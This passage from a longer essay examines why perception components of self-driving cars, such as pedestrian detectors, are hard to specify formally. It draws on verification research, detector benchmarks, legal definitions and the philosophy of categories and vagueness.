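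Partial specifications are still useful when engineers treat them as aids rather than definitions. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using them to choose a type of network, penalise violations during training and check outputs while the car drives. For example, if the perception function reports a pedestrian 4 metres tall, a simple comparison can raise an alarm because the height is already a number in the output.

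### Specifying the whole system

The advice in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* is to change the problem. Seshia and colleagues argue that a formal specification of the perception component may be unnecessary, and that engineers should specify the behaviour of the entire system instead. For automatic emergency braking, the 2018 survey writes this requirement as

G[AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

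Here x_AV is the position of the autonomous vehicle, x_env is the position of an object in its environment, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. Whenever the vehicle is moving, it must be farther than Δ from the object. A fixed Δ is too crude for a traffic jam, but engineers can make Δ depend on speed.

The formula treats all objects alike, so the word "pedestrian" is unnecessary. More importantly, its variables describe the road rather than the camera image. In a simulation, the settings fix where every object is, so anyone can calculate whether a run satisfies the formula. The settings also fix which objects are pedestrians, so G(Ped → Brake) would work equally well as a system-level specification.

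The advice solves the problem of stating what the car should do. But to prove that the car does it, a verifier needs a model of everything between the road and the brakes, including how a scene turns into pixel values and how the network responds to them. This moves the difficulty from the property Φ to the environment model E. For a rule about distance, that seems like progress, because people can agree on what the rule means and test whether a car obeys it.

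### Searching an emergency-braking system for failures

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) shows how engineers can use a system-level specification to search for failures when they cannot prove that the system meets it. The system consists of a camera, a neural network that classifies the images, a braking controller and a simulated car. The requirement, written in signal temporal logic, is that the distance to an obstacle ahead never falls below a limit, such as 5 metres. Signal temporal logic extends linear temporal logic to quantities that vary continuously, and it gives each run a margin, which here is the smallest distance during the run minus the limit. With a limit of 5 metres, the margin is 2 if the smallest distance is 7 metres and −1 if it is 4 metres. The aim is to find a run with a negative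 margin, which violates the requirement.

Searching through all possible images is infeasible, so the analysis begins without the network. It simulates the car once with a perfect classifier and once with a classifier that is always wrong, and determines which starting speeds and distances are safe in each case. The starting points that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the one that is always wrong form the region of uncertainty, where the network's mistakes could make the car unsafe.

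As a simplified example, suppose the car must stay at least 5 metres from a stationary obstacle. It travels toward the obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 10 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 metres to stop. With a perfect classifier, it brakes at once and must start at least 25 metres away. With a classifier that never detects the obstacle, it covers 80 metres in a 4-second simulation and must start at least 85 metres away. The region of uncertainty therefore runs from 25 to 85 metres. Below 25 metres, the car gets too close even with a perfect classifier.

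Next, they test the real network only on pictures from this region. In one example, the pictures show a car on a desert road and vary in three ways: how far to the side the car is, how far away it is, and how bright the picture is. Each picture corresponds to a point in a cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. The tester needs no definition of "car" because each picture was made with a car in it. When the network misses the car, the tester runs the complete system from the corresponding starting point. If the distance falls below the limit, the tester has found a real system failure.

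Dreossi and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from the cube for two well-known networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3. Inception-v3 recognised the car more often. AlexNet recognised it better in either of the two lanes than in the middle of the road, which suggested that its training data lacked pictures of cars in the middle. Inception-v3 had one failure surrounded by correct answers. They also built a simpler function for each network by interpolating between the sampled points. On 300 random test pictures, the function disagreed with its network 8.67% of the time for AlexNet and 17.33% for Inception-v3. Even with one car, one road and three adjustable numbers, the answers at the sampled points did not reliably predict the answers between them.

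Dreossi and colleagues state that one can't expect to prove such systems correct. Their search for failures ends when it finds one or runs out of resources. The region of uncertainty can also be too small for some designs, because it leaves out starting points that are safe with an always-wrong classifier. Leaving them out makes sense if every additional detection only makes the car brake sooner. But a car that can also swerve might be safe if it always or never detects the obstacle, yet crash if it detects the obstacle in one frame, begins to swerve and loses it in the next.

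### What a compositional proof would need

Verification of large systems usually works by composition. Engineers prove a property of each component, and then prove that these properties together imply the requirement for the whole system. For the emergency brake, the proof would have two steps:

1. The perception function satisfies C.
2. If the perception function satisfies C, the controller and the car satisfy Φ.

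An obvious objection to the advice about whole systems is that its first step still needs a property C of the perception function, which the advice was supposed to make unnecessary. One can try to derive C by working backwards from Φ. In the simplified calculation, the perception function must report the obstacle by the time it is 25 metres away and keep reporting it until the car has stopped. This requirement is precise, and engineers can use it to identify harmless errors. But to prove that a network that receives pixels meets it, a verifier still needs the missing formula that specifies which images show an obstacle within 25 metres.

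Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on the network's inputs from the system-level specification. In the 2018 survey, they acknowledge that these constraints guide the search for counterexamples but are not a specification for the network. Another option is to prove that the rest of the system is safe if perception errors stay within a stated limit.

Recent work on planning still depends on assumptions of this sort. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review methods that prepare a car for events such as a sensor failure or another driver cutting in. They write the safety requirement as

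G(σ = m ⇒ x ∈ Safe(m)), for every mode m

The mode σ is the kind of situation the car is in, such as "the other driver is cutting in", and x is the car's state. One large group of methods enforces this requirement by assuming that the car knows the mode or can reliably infer it. For example, the car might treat a cut-in as certain once its estimated probability exceeds 0.95. Zheng and colleagues note that the result depends on how reliable that inference is. Across the literature, they find that methods for physical hazards typically provide formal guarantees, whereas methods for hazards that depend on what something means, or that differ from the training data, still rely heavily on empirical testing.

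## Categories without definitions: family resemblance and prototypes

Salay and Czarnecki attribute the missing specification of a pedestrian detector to the way people categorise. They cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples have to supply the rest. If so, the problem exists even without a camera, because people who see pedestrians every day couldn't say exactly what one is. The evidence is part of a long dispute in philosophy and psychology about whether everyday words have definitions.

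### The classical view

According to the classical view, they do. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe it as the view that most concepts encode conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under them. The standard example is "bachelor":

Bachelor(x) ↔ Adult(x) ∧ Male(x) ∧ ¬Married(x)

The double arrow means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Such a formula for Ped would be useful to an engineer if the predicates on the right were easier to define than Ped itself.

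The view's main problem is that few everyday words have yielded definitions like this one. People can also have a concept while being badly wrong about what it applies to. Laurence and Margolis give the example of smallpox, which people once blamed on evil spirits. Those people were referring to the same disease that doctors later explained, so their beliefs about spirits can't have defined the word. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used such cases to argue that the nature of a thing helps to fix what a word like "smallpox" refers to. Their argument doesn't help much with "pedestrian", since pedestrians have no hidden nature for science to discover.

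### Wittgenstein on games

Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked the classical view in sections 66 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks the reader to compare board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests, and to look for a common feature instead of assuming that there must be one. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it cannot win. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring o' roses takes hardly any. Each comparison turns up similarities that disappear in the next. Wittgenstein likens games to a family whose members share build, eye colour or gait in various combinations, and to a thread that is strong because many fibres overlap, though none runs its whole length.

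Wittgenstein holds that the word "game" is usable without a definition, although anyone can draw a boundary around it for a special purpose. Similarly, people measured distances in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. To explain what a game is, a speaker describes some games and adds that these and similar things are games. Wittgenstein considers this a proper explanation, not a substitute for a definition that the speaker has failed to find.

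One could reply to this argument that philosophers hadn't looked hard enough for a definition. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits proposed that playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This fits golf, where players could carry the ball to the hole, much better than it fits ring-a-ring o' roses. But even if Suits is right, people used the word "game" successfully for centuries without his definition.

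### A category with no common feature and an exact definition

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, describe the pattern as a set of items of the form AB, BC, CD, DE. Each item shares at least one element with another, but few or no elements are common to all. In one of their experiments, students learned artificial categories with this structure, such as these six strings of letters:

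JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter occurs in all six strings. The students had to tell them apart from a second group, which included CTRVG and ZKDWN and shared no letters with the first. Yet the first group has a simple definition: a string belongs to it if and only if it contains M or Q.

Family resemblance is therefore compatible with an exact definition, if the definition may contain "or". It is also compatible with sharp boundaries, because it is clear which group each of these strings belongs to. Wittgenstein considered the reply that games have in common the disjunction of all their shared properties, and dismissed it as playing with words. His objection may be fair as to what "common" means, but an "or" is no problem for formal verification, and the formula for a ReLU unit already contained one. "Game" is hard to define this way in practice because the list of alternatives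 would have to cover every game that people might invent.

### Attribute lists and typicality

Rosch and Mervis also tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They chose 20 members from each of six categories (furniture, vehicle, fruit, weapon, vegetable and clothing) and asked 400 psychology students to list their attributes. Each student had a minute and a half for each of six items, and 20 students described each item. An attribute's weight, from 1 to 20, was the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. For example, if a bicycle had only wheels, pedals and a seat, and 15 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, 2 had pedals and 12 had a seat, the bicycle's score would be 29.

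In each of four categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Some of the shared attributes didn't distinguish members from non-members. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of bread. The scores closely matched earlier ratings of how typical each item was of its category, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

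The five most typical vehicles, from car to train, had 36 attributes in common. The five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had two. Rosch and Mervis think this explains why their participants, who were probably thinking of the most typical examples, felt sure that each category had many common features even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample.

A prototype is such a central or summary case. According to prototype theory, people judge whether something belongs to a category by how similar it is to the prototype. A simple version is:

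x belongs to the category if w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x) ≥ t

Each f is 1 if x has a certain attribute and 0 otherwise, each w is the weight of that attribute, and t is a threshold. No single attribute has to be necessary. This is also a formula, and a verifier could handle it easily if someone supplied formulas for the attributes.

"Vehicle" and "furniture" are broad categories, whereas "pedestrian" is arguably a narrower one, like "car" or "chair". Rosch and Mervis tested six of these narrower categories using 15 pictures of each. Family resemblance again predicted typicality, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars, but many more attributes were common to all members than in the broad categories. The pictures also excluded doubtful cases, because the judges had chosen only objects that people would clearly call a car, a chair and so on. The evidence that common features are missing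 is therefore weaker for words like "pedestrian" than for "vehicle". Common features don't amount to a definition, though, because things outside the category can share them, as trucks share wheels with cars.

### Disagreement about membership

The linguist William Labov studied category membership in *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973). He showed people line drawings of vessels with the same depth but increasing width, and asked them to name each one. Almost everyone called the narrowest vessels cups. As the width increased, more people said "bowl", but there was no width at which they all switched. When Labov asked them to imagine the vessels filled with mashed potatoes, they switched to "bowl" at smaller widths. The drawings were the same, so no formula over the drawing alone could reproduce both sets of answers.

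Labov nevertheless wrote a rule for "cup". A round container is a cup if its width-to-depth ratio is close enough to 1, and features such as a handle allow the ratio to be further from 1. The rule is quantitative and allows for context, but its inputs are measurements of a vessel and facts about its use.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, showed 30 students 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked them in two sessions whether the first item belonged to the second category. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed and often changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

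Twenty years later, Hampton reanalysed their data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the probability of a "yes" largely followed typicality, as one would expect if people judge membership by comparing similarity with a threshold. There were systematic exceptions, some from unfamiliar items and others from items that people associate with a category for reasons other than membership.

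### The odd-number objection

Many psychologists took graded ratings as a sign that a category has no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this inference by repeating Rosch's experiments with two kinds of category. Sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable were standard examples for prototype theory, while odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure supposedly have clear definitions.

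People gave graded ratings for both kinds of category. They considered 3 a better odd number than 447, although both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. They were also faster to confirm that good examples belonged to their category. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership was a matter of degree. They judged categories such as "odd number" to be well defined, but still gave graded ratings for them. So graded ratings don't show that a category lacks a definition.

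The letter strings support the same conclusion. Students ranked the middle strings as more typical than the outer ones, although all six were full members and the rule "contains M or Q" defined the group. Rosch and Mervis believed their principle applied whether or not a category had formal criteria for membership.

Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory to explain their results, in which a concept has a core that determines its members and an identification procedure that people use to recognise them quickly. Typicality affects only the identification procedure. If this is right, "fruit" might also have a definition as its core, which rating experiments would not reveal. They also argue that lists of features are in general too poor to describe mental categories, which is as much a problem for prototypes as for definitions.

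Defenders of prototypes can also point to evidence other than ratings. People change their minds from one session to the next about whether bookends are furniture, but nobody who understands "odd number" does so about whether 447 is odd. This is good evidence that "furniture" is less exact than "odd number", but it doesn't rule out a definition, because a definition can be as vague as the word it defines. As Laurence and Margolis point out, "black cat" means a cat that is black, even though some cats are between grey and black. The more basic problem for the classical view is that nobody has produced a definition of "furniture".

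### Exemplars and theories

Prototype theory also has rivals that do without definitions. Exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, does away with the summary. People remember individual cases and compare a new object with all of them. In a common version, the probability that someone puts x in category A rather than B is

P(A | x) = S_A(x) / (S_A(x) + S_B(x))

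where S_A(x) is the total similarity of x to the remembered members of A, and S_B(x) is the same for B. If a figure's total similarity is 3 to remembered pedestrians and 1 to remembered cyclists, the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.75. To apply this to images, one would need a measure of similarity that matches human judgement, which pixel-by-pixel distance does not.

Gregory Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that similarity depends on what people know about the world. If a guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, the others may conclude that he is drunk. Nobody would list jumping into pools as an attribute of drunk people, but being drunk explains what he did. In the same way, someone might group wheelchair users with pedestrians because both move at walking speed and use the pavement. On this theory, a complete account of "pedestrian" would have to include some knowledge of traffic.

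### Who is a pedestrian?

A common dictionary definition of "pedestrian" is "a person going on foot". It has the classical form:

Ped(x) ↔ Person(x) ∧ OnFoot(x)

It excludes wheelchair users, and if "going" is meant strictly, it also excludes anyone standing at the kerb. Lawmakers need something more deliberate. A European agreement of 1971, which supplements the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, extends the category to people who push a pram, a wheelchair or a bicycle, and to disabled people in wheelchairs that they propel themselves or that move at walking pace. Under section 467 of the California Vehicle Code, a pedestrian is a person who is afoot or uses a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle, with an extension for people who need a motorised wheelchair. Here is how four hard cases come out:

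| Case | Dictionary | 1971 agreement | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | no | yes, if self-propelled or at walking pace | yes |
| Person pushing a bicycle | yes | yes | yes |
| Child in a pushchair | no | covers the adult pushing, doesn't mention the child | yes, if being pushed counts as using |
| Rider on a kick scooter | unclear | not mentioned | yes |

The person pushing a bicycle, like the woman a self-driving test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, is a pedestrian under all three definitions. The scooter rider is harder to classify. The Vienna Convention defines a cycle as a vehicle with at least two wheels that the people on it propel by muscle power, in particular with pedals or hand-cranks. A kick scooter arguably fits this definition, so its rider could be a pedestrian in California and a cyclist under the Convention. Each classification draws a boundary for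 a special purpose, as Wittgenstein allowed, so neither is a mistake about what pedestrians really are.

An engineer could do the same and settle every row of the table by decree. The result might begin like this, with ∨ for "or" and 2 metres per second as the limit for walking pace:

Ped(x) ↔ Person(x) ∧ (OnFoot(x) ∨ (InWheelchair(x) ∧ speed(x) ≤ 2) ∨ …)

This would remove much of the uncertainty about who counts, and a verifier could work with its logical form. But Person, OnFoot and InWheelchair have no formula over pixels either, and even speed(x) requires the car to have located x first.

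Defining a category does not by itself give engineers a formula for it over pixels. Regulations fix the shape, colour and lettering of stop signs, but engineers still have no such formula for them. The same problem arises with odd numbers. A whole number n is odd if and only if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, but this definition applies to n, and a camera supplies only brightness values. Someone verifying a program that reads house numbers from photographs and reports whether they are odd would therefore have no formula for which images show odd numbers.

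## Why perceptual concepts are learned from examples

Most people can spot a pedestrian at a glance but can't explain how. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit and summed it up by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is that people can recognise a familiar face among thousands of others without being able to say how they do it.

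People can follow rules that they can't state, so the fact that a skill is tacit doesn't prove that it follows no rule, or that a computer can acquire it only from examples. English speakers form plurals by adding an "s" sound to "cat", a "z" sound to "dog" and an extra syllable to "horse". Few of them could say why, but linguists can explain that the ending depends on the last sound of the word. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave a rule for balancing on a bicycle that cyclists follow without knowing it. For a given angle of lean, the cyclist has to steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

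Polanyi's observation therefore shows only that engineers can't get a formula for "pedestrian" by asking people how they see. Engineers might still work one out another way, as linguists did for plurals, or they might have to fit one to examples. The history of pedestrian detectors is a good test because engineers designed large parts of them by hand for years.

### What engineers designed and what they fitted

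*Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020) explains that detection can be treated as a series of classifications, in which a program decides whether each window of the image contains a pedestrian, one window at a time. In 2005, Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published a detector of this kind based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It measures how brightness changes around each pixel in a window of 64 by 128 pixels. Suppose the pixels to the left and right of a given pixel have brightness 60 and 100, and those above and below have 50 and 80. The horizontal change is 40 and the vertical change is 30, so the gradient has a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50 and an angle of about 37 degrees.

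The program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. For each cell, it adds up the gradient strengths in nine bins of 20 degrees each, so this pixel adds 50 to the bin for 20 to 40 degrees. (The actual method splits the 50 between neighbouring bins.) It then rescales the totals within overlapping blocks of four cells, which reduces the effect of lighting. The result is a list of 3,780 numbers, h₁(x) to h₃₇₈₀(x), and the detector reports a pedestrian if

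w₁h₁(x) + … + w₃₇₈₀h₃₇₈₀(x) ≥ t

This is the weighted sum from prototype theory, with gradients in place of attributes. Dalal and Triggs chose the cells, bins and rescaling by hand. They set the weights and the threshold t from windows with and without people, using a support vector machine, a method that finds a weighted sum to separate two groups of examples.

Deformable part models, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues introduced in 2008, add flexibility. They use one coarse HOG template for the whole figure and several finer templates for its parts. Each part has a usual position, and the program subtracts a penalty for moving it. If a part scores 5 at its usual position and 9 slightly lower down, where the penalty is 3, the program uses the lower position and counts 6. The engineers chose the number of parts and the form of the penalty. Training determined the templates, the usual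 positions and the size of the penalties. The training images had boxes around whole people only, with no labels for legs or other parts, so the program had to find useful parts itself.

### Error rates on one benchmark

Researchers have compared these detectors on the Caltech benchmark, which *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, describes in detail. The benchmark consists of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles, with 350,000 boxes that people drew around about 2,300 pedestrians. Lowering a detector's threshold makes it miss fewer pedestrians but raise more false alarms, so the usual measure, the log-average miss rate, averages the miss rate over thresholds that produce between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. The standard test counts only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

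The first five results below come from *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (Benenson, Omran and colleagues, 2014), which compared more than 40 detectors. The last two come from *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016). INRIA is an older and smaller collection of photographs.

| Detector | Training images | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
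| Viola–Jones (2003), simple brightness patterns | INRIA | 94.7% |
| HOG (2005) | INRIA | 68.5% |
| Deformable part model (2010 version) | INRIA | 63.3% |
| SquaresChnFtrs, decision trees over gradients and colours | INRIA | 50.2% |
| SquaresChnFtrs | Caltech | 34.8% |
| Checkerboards (2015), same family with more filters | Caltech | 18.5% |
| Similar detector plus a neural network (2016) | Caltech, with a network pre-trained on other photographs | 14.2% |

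The table has two rows for SquaresChnFtrs, which is the same design trained on different data. Its miss rate was 15 percentage points lower when it learned from Caltech images. Some of the progress in the table is therefore due to better-matched training data.

Hand-designed features nevertheless remained competitive for a long time. One network in the comparison learned directly from the pixels of INRIA photographs and missed 77.2% of pedestrians, more than HOG did. In 2014, Benenson and colleagues saw no clear evidence that deep networks were good at learning features for this task. Such evidence soon appeared, at first from detectors that combined hand-designed and learned features. *Pedestrian Detection Inspired by Appearance Constancy and Shape Symmetry* (2015) reports that one of these, CompACT-Deep, reached a miss rate of 11.7%.

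Even the hand-designed features depended on examples, since engineers found most of them by trying variants on labelled images and keeping those that scored well. The final decision rule always came from training. SquaresChnFtrs uses 2,048 small decision trees with three comparisons each, or 6,144 comparisons in total. A person could write down that many thresholds, but nobody knows how to choose good ones without trying them on images, which is what training does. This history suggests that learning is the only method people have found, though it doesn't rule out others.

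The results also count against starting from people's own descriptions of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a deformable part model could serve as a specification language, because it resembles a wire-frame body and a program can check it against pixels, though they acknowledge that it is partly trained. But Benenson and colleagues found that detectors without parts consistently beat deformable part models, and saw no clear evidence that parts were needed except when something hides part of the person. Averaged over the thresholds in the test, the version in the table rejects most pedestrians. A verifier that used it as the specification would count a perfect detector as wrong about all of those people. Variants trained on Caltech rejected fewer, around 38%, but that is still far too many.

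Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors with human experts, who marked pedestrians in single frames shown in random order so that they couldn't use motion. When the detectors found about 95% of pedestrians, they made ten times as many errors as the experts. They commonly mistook vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights for pedestrians.

Later detectors closed much of this gap for nearby pedestrians. *Too Far to See?* (2017) reports a miss rate of 1.88% for near pedestrians but 41.85% for far ones, on a slightly stricter version of the measure. In Dollár's terms, a near pedestrian is at least 80 pixels tall (a 1.8-metre adult within about 22 metres), and a far one is under 30 pixels (the same adult beyond 60 metres). People also have trouble reliably identifying pedestrians under 30 pixels tall. By 2020, the leading detectors missed only a few per cent of pedestrians on the standard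 test. By late 2025, some of the most capable detectors were built to find any object a user names, rather than pedestrians specifically.

### Two functions with the same training images

Training produces a function that fits a finite number of examples, at least approximately. Many other functions fit the same examples. Consider images of 2 by 2 pixels, each either lit or dark, and suppose a "pedestrian" is an upright bar, meaning two lit pixels one above the other. An engineer labels four images and considers two functions:

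f(x) = yes if both left pixels are lit or both right pixels are lit

g(x) = yes if both left pixels are lit

| Lit pixels | Label | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no |
| both left | yes | yes | yes |
| both top | no | no | no |
| both bottom | no | no | no |
| both right | not in the training set | yes | no |

Both functions classify every training image correctly, but g misses a pedestrian on the right. Of the 16 possible images, 12 are unlabelled, so 2¹² = 4,096 functions fit the training set perfectly. Adding the bar on the right as a fifth example rules out g but leaves 2,048 functions. Only a training set that contains all 16 images leaves exactly one function, and for real photographs, a list of every possible image with its label would be impossibly long.

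The training method determines which of these functions results. A method biased toward short formulas would produce g, while one that treats the left and right sides alike would produce f. Both biases are reasonable, and neither is part of the training set. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have a built-in tendency to treat a pattern alike wherever it appears, which would favour f here. But a similar choice arises for every other way new images can differ from the training images, such as snow or unusual clothing.

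Real pedestrian detectors with the same design also often disagree when they are trained on different examples, even if all the examples are labelled for pedestrians. Benenson and colleagues trained SquaresChnFtrs on different collections of labelled street images. On INRIA's test images, it missed 17.4% of pedestrians after training on INRIA but 55.8% after training on KITTI, a collection filmed from a car in Germany. On a third collection, ETH, it missed 56.3% after training on INRIA and 76.1% after training on Caltech.

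### Is a training set a specification?

Salay and Czarnecki's claim that a training set is no substitute for a specification fits these results. A verifier can't determine from the four labels above whether f or g is correct. Adding the training method to the specification, so that the correct function is whichever one the method produces from the data, doesn't solve this. Every network trained that way would then be correct by definition, and the specification would no longer be independent of the system under verification.

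In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view, at least for some functions. They trace "pedestrian" through the dictionary to "person" and then to "human", and observe that each definition replaces one word with another that also needs defining. Data may then be the only way to specify what a system should do, so they want engineers to treat the dataset as part of the specification.

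Four labelled images are equivalent to four formal constraints, such as "if both left pixels are lit and the others are dark, the answer is yes". Each constraint is precise and easy to check. Together they form a partial specification, but a very weak one, because it constrains only those four images.

A bigger problem is that some labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found missing people, false annotations and badly placed boxes in the Caltech data. Many of the boxes were misplaced because the labelling software had filled in positions between frames, and people bob up and down as they walk. Annotators who could watch the whole video relabelled the images for the study. Training one detector on the improved labels reduced its miss rate from 17.2% to 13.0%, measured against the improved test labels. If the original training set had been the specification, its labels would have been correct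 by definition, and nobody would have had grounds for changing them. The annotators were applying an unwritten standard that existed outside the data.

Delseny and colleagues' requirements also depend on such a standard. They say that a dataset used as part of a specification must be correct, complete and representative. "Correct" has to mean that the labels match what people intended. They point out that nobody can show that a sample is representative when the distribution it comes from is unknown. They consider this more manageable for mammograms, which always show the same part of the body under controlled conditions, than for images from an open environment such as a street.

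A dataset is therefore better understood as evidence of what people mean by "pedestrian" than as a definition. It may be the best written evidence available for this concept, which is the strongest part of Delseny and colleagues' case. But the evidence is incomplete because Zhang's annotators marked posters, statues and other human shapes as regions to ignore, so the corrected benchmark doesn't classify the cases that a definition would have to settle.

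### Finding objects from a word

Newer models seem to avoid the need for a pedestrian dataset. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and marks every matching object in an image or video. Its training data contain 4 million concept labels, including hard negatives, which are easy to mistake for a match. The paper reports twice the accuracy of earlier systems on this task. That figure covers all kinds of objects, so it can't be compared with the pedestrian miss rates on Caltech.

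With the previous version, SAM 2, a user indicated an object by clicking on it or drawing a box around it. According to *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025), SAM 3 instead relies on a learned space in which it can relate words to visual features. In simplified form, the model reports a region r of the image if

match(T("pedestrian"), V(r)) ≥ t

T turns the phrase into a list of numbers, V does the same for the region, and "match" measures how well the two lists fit together. Training determines all three. The user supplies only the word "pedestrian", and the network's weights contain everything that distinguishes pedestrians from lamp posts.

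Typing the word therefore selects a condition on pixels but does not define one that anyone can inspect. An engineer could type a more exact phrase, such as "person on foot or in a wheelchair". This may well improve the results, but the effect of "person", "foot" and "wheelchair" also depends on the model's weights. The engineer also cannot tell from the wording whether the new phrase covers a child in a pushchair. The only way to find out is to test it on pictures of children in pushchairs, and someone has to decide beforehand whether they should count. The same is true when a verifier uses the model as a predicate.

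SAM 3 also accepts example images, with or without words. A user can mark one object and ask for others like it, much as Wittgenstein's speaker explains "game" by giving examples. Explaining by example usually works between people because they tend to agree on what counts as similar. For SAM 3, the training data and method determine what counts as similar, and 4 million labels still leave open a choice like the one between f and g.

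## Borderline cases and the logics proposed for them

More labels would not settle every image, because there are figures about which people who know all the facts still have no answer. Suppose a camera films a cyclist who brakes, swings a leg over the saddle, steps down and walks on beside the bicycle. The film lasts three seconds at 30 frames per second, and the frames are numbered from 0 to 90. Frame 0 plainly shows a cyclist. Frame 90 shows a person pushing a bicycle, who is a pedestrian under all three definitions compared earlier. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, which makes the following argument tempting:

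1. The figure in frame 0 is a cyclist.
2. For every n from 0 to 89, if the figure in frame n is a cyclist, so is the figure in frame n + 1.
3. Therefore, the figure in frame 90 is a cyclist.

This is a sorites paradox, a form of argument traditionally traced to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides, who used the example of baldness and hairs. The conclusion is false and premise 1 is true, so premise 2 seems to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports the logician George Boolos's observation that such a premise is absurd anyway, since it directly implies "if the figure in frame 0 is a cyclist, so is the figure in frame 90". But in ordinary logic, if premise 2 is false, then some frame shows a cyclist and the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later, does not, and few people believe that the word "cyclist" is that exact.

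Vagueness is this lack of a sharp boundary. The frames in the middle are borderline cases, to which "cyclist" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A word can be vague even if no borderline case exists. Fine (1975) points out in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that "bald" would still be vague in a world where everyone was either hairy or hairless. Similarly, "pedestrian" is still vague even if a collection of street images contains no dismounting riders. Kinds of object that nobody foresaw raise a separate problem, called open texture. In what follows, frames 0 to 30 are clear cases of a cyclist, frames 60 to 90 are clear cases of a pedestrian, and the 29 frames in between are borderline.

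### Noise, ambiguity and ignorance

A borderline case differs from a case that is hard to see. In fog, a camera may not show whether a figure 50 metres away is riding or walking, but a better sensor or a shorter distance would settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases as borderline only relative to a method. Its example is a boy whose appearance doesn't settle whether he is obese, but whose mother can calculate his body mass index. In an absolute borderline case, no method settles the question. An engineer could measure the speed of the rider in frame 45, the position of both his feet and the share of his weight on the saddle, and still not know whether to call him a cyclist.

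Fine defines the word "nice", applied to numbers, in three ways to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity and from lack of knowledge. In the first, the only rules are that a number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. "Nice" is then vague, because the rules leave 13, 14 and 15 undecided, and no discovery about those numbers would decide them. In the second, "nice" has two complete definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", so it is ambiguous, and a speaker can say which one they meant. In the third, "nice" means "greater than 15" and is neither vague nor ambiguous, though some facts about nice numbers may still be unknown, such as whether they include infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2).

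Detectors also produce intermediate numbers, but a score of 0.5 for "pedestrian" does not mean that the label is half true. Suppose a detector gives this score to 100 images, and its scores are well calibrated, so about half of the figures really are pedestrians. All 100 may be clear cases in bad light, 50 people on foot and 50 on bicycles, with no borderline case among them. In *RELAX*, Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues (2010) explain that fuzzy logic concerns how much something belongs to a set, while probability concerns how likely it is to belong. Burton's hypothetical network lowered its score for the same person from 83% to 26% between two frames, although the person was just as much a pedestrian in both.

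A score may also reflect disagreement between the people who labelled the training images. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, shows how a smooth curve for "tall" can arise from thresholds that are each sharp. The thresholds vary around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, and the curve gives the probability that a man's height exceeds a threshold picked at random. This probability is 0.5 at 180 centimetres and about 0.84 at 185. Similarly, if half of all labellers would call the figure in frame 45 a pedestrian, a score of 0.5 correctly predicts the proportion who say yes, even though each labeller gives a definite yes or no.

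### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

According to epistemicism, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On this view, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Vagueness* (1994), there is a last frame that shows a cyclist, but we can't know which one it is.

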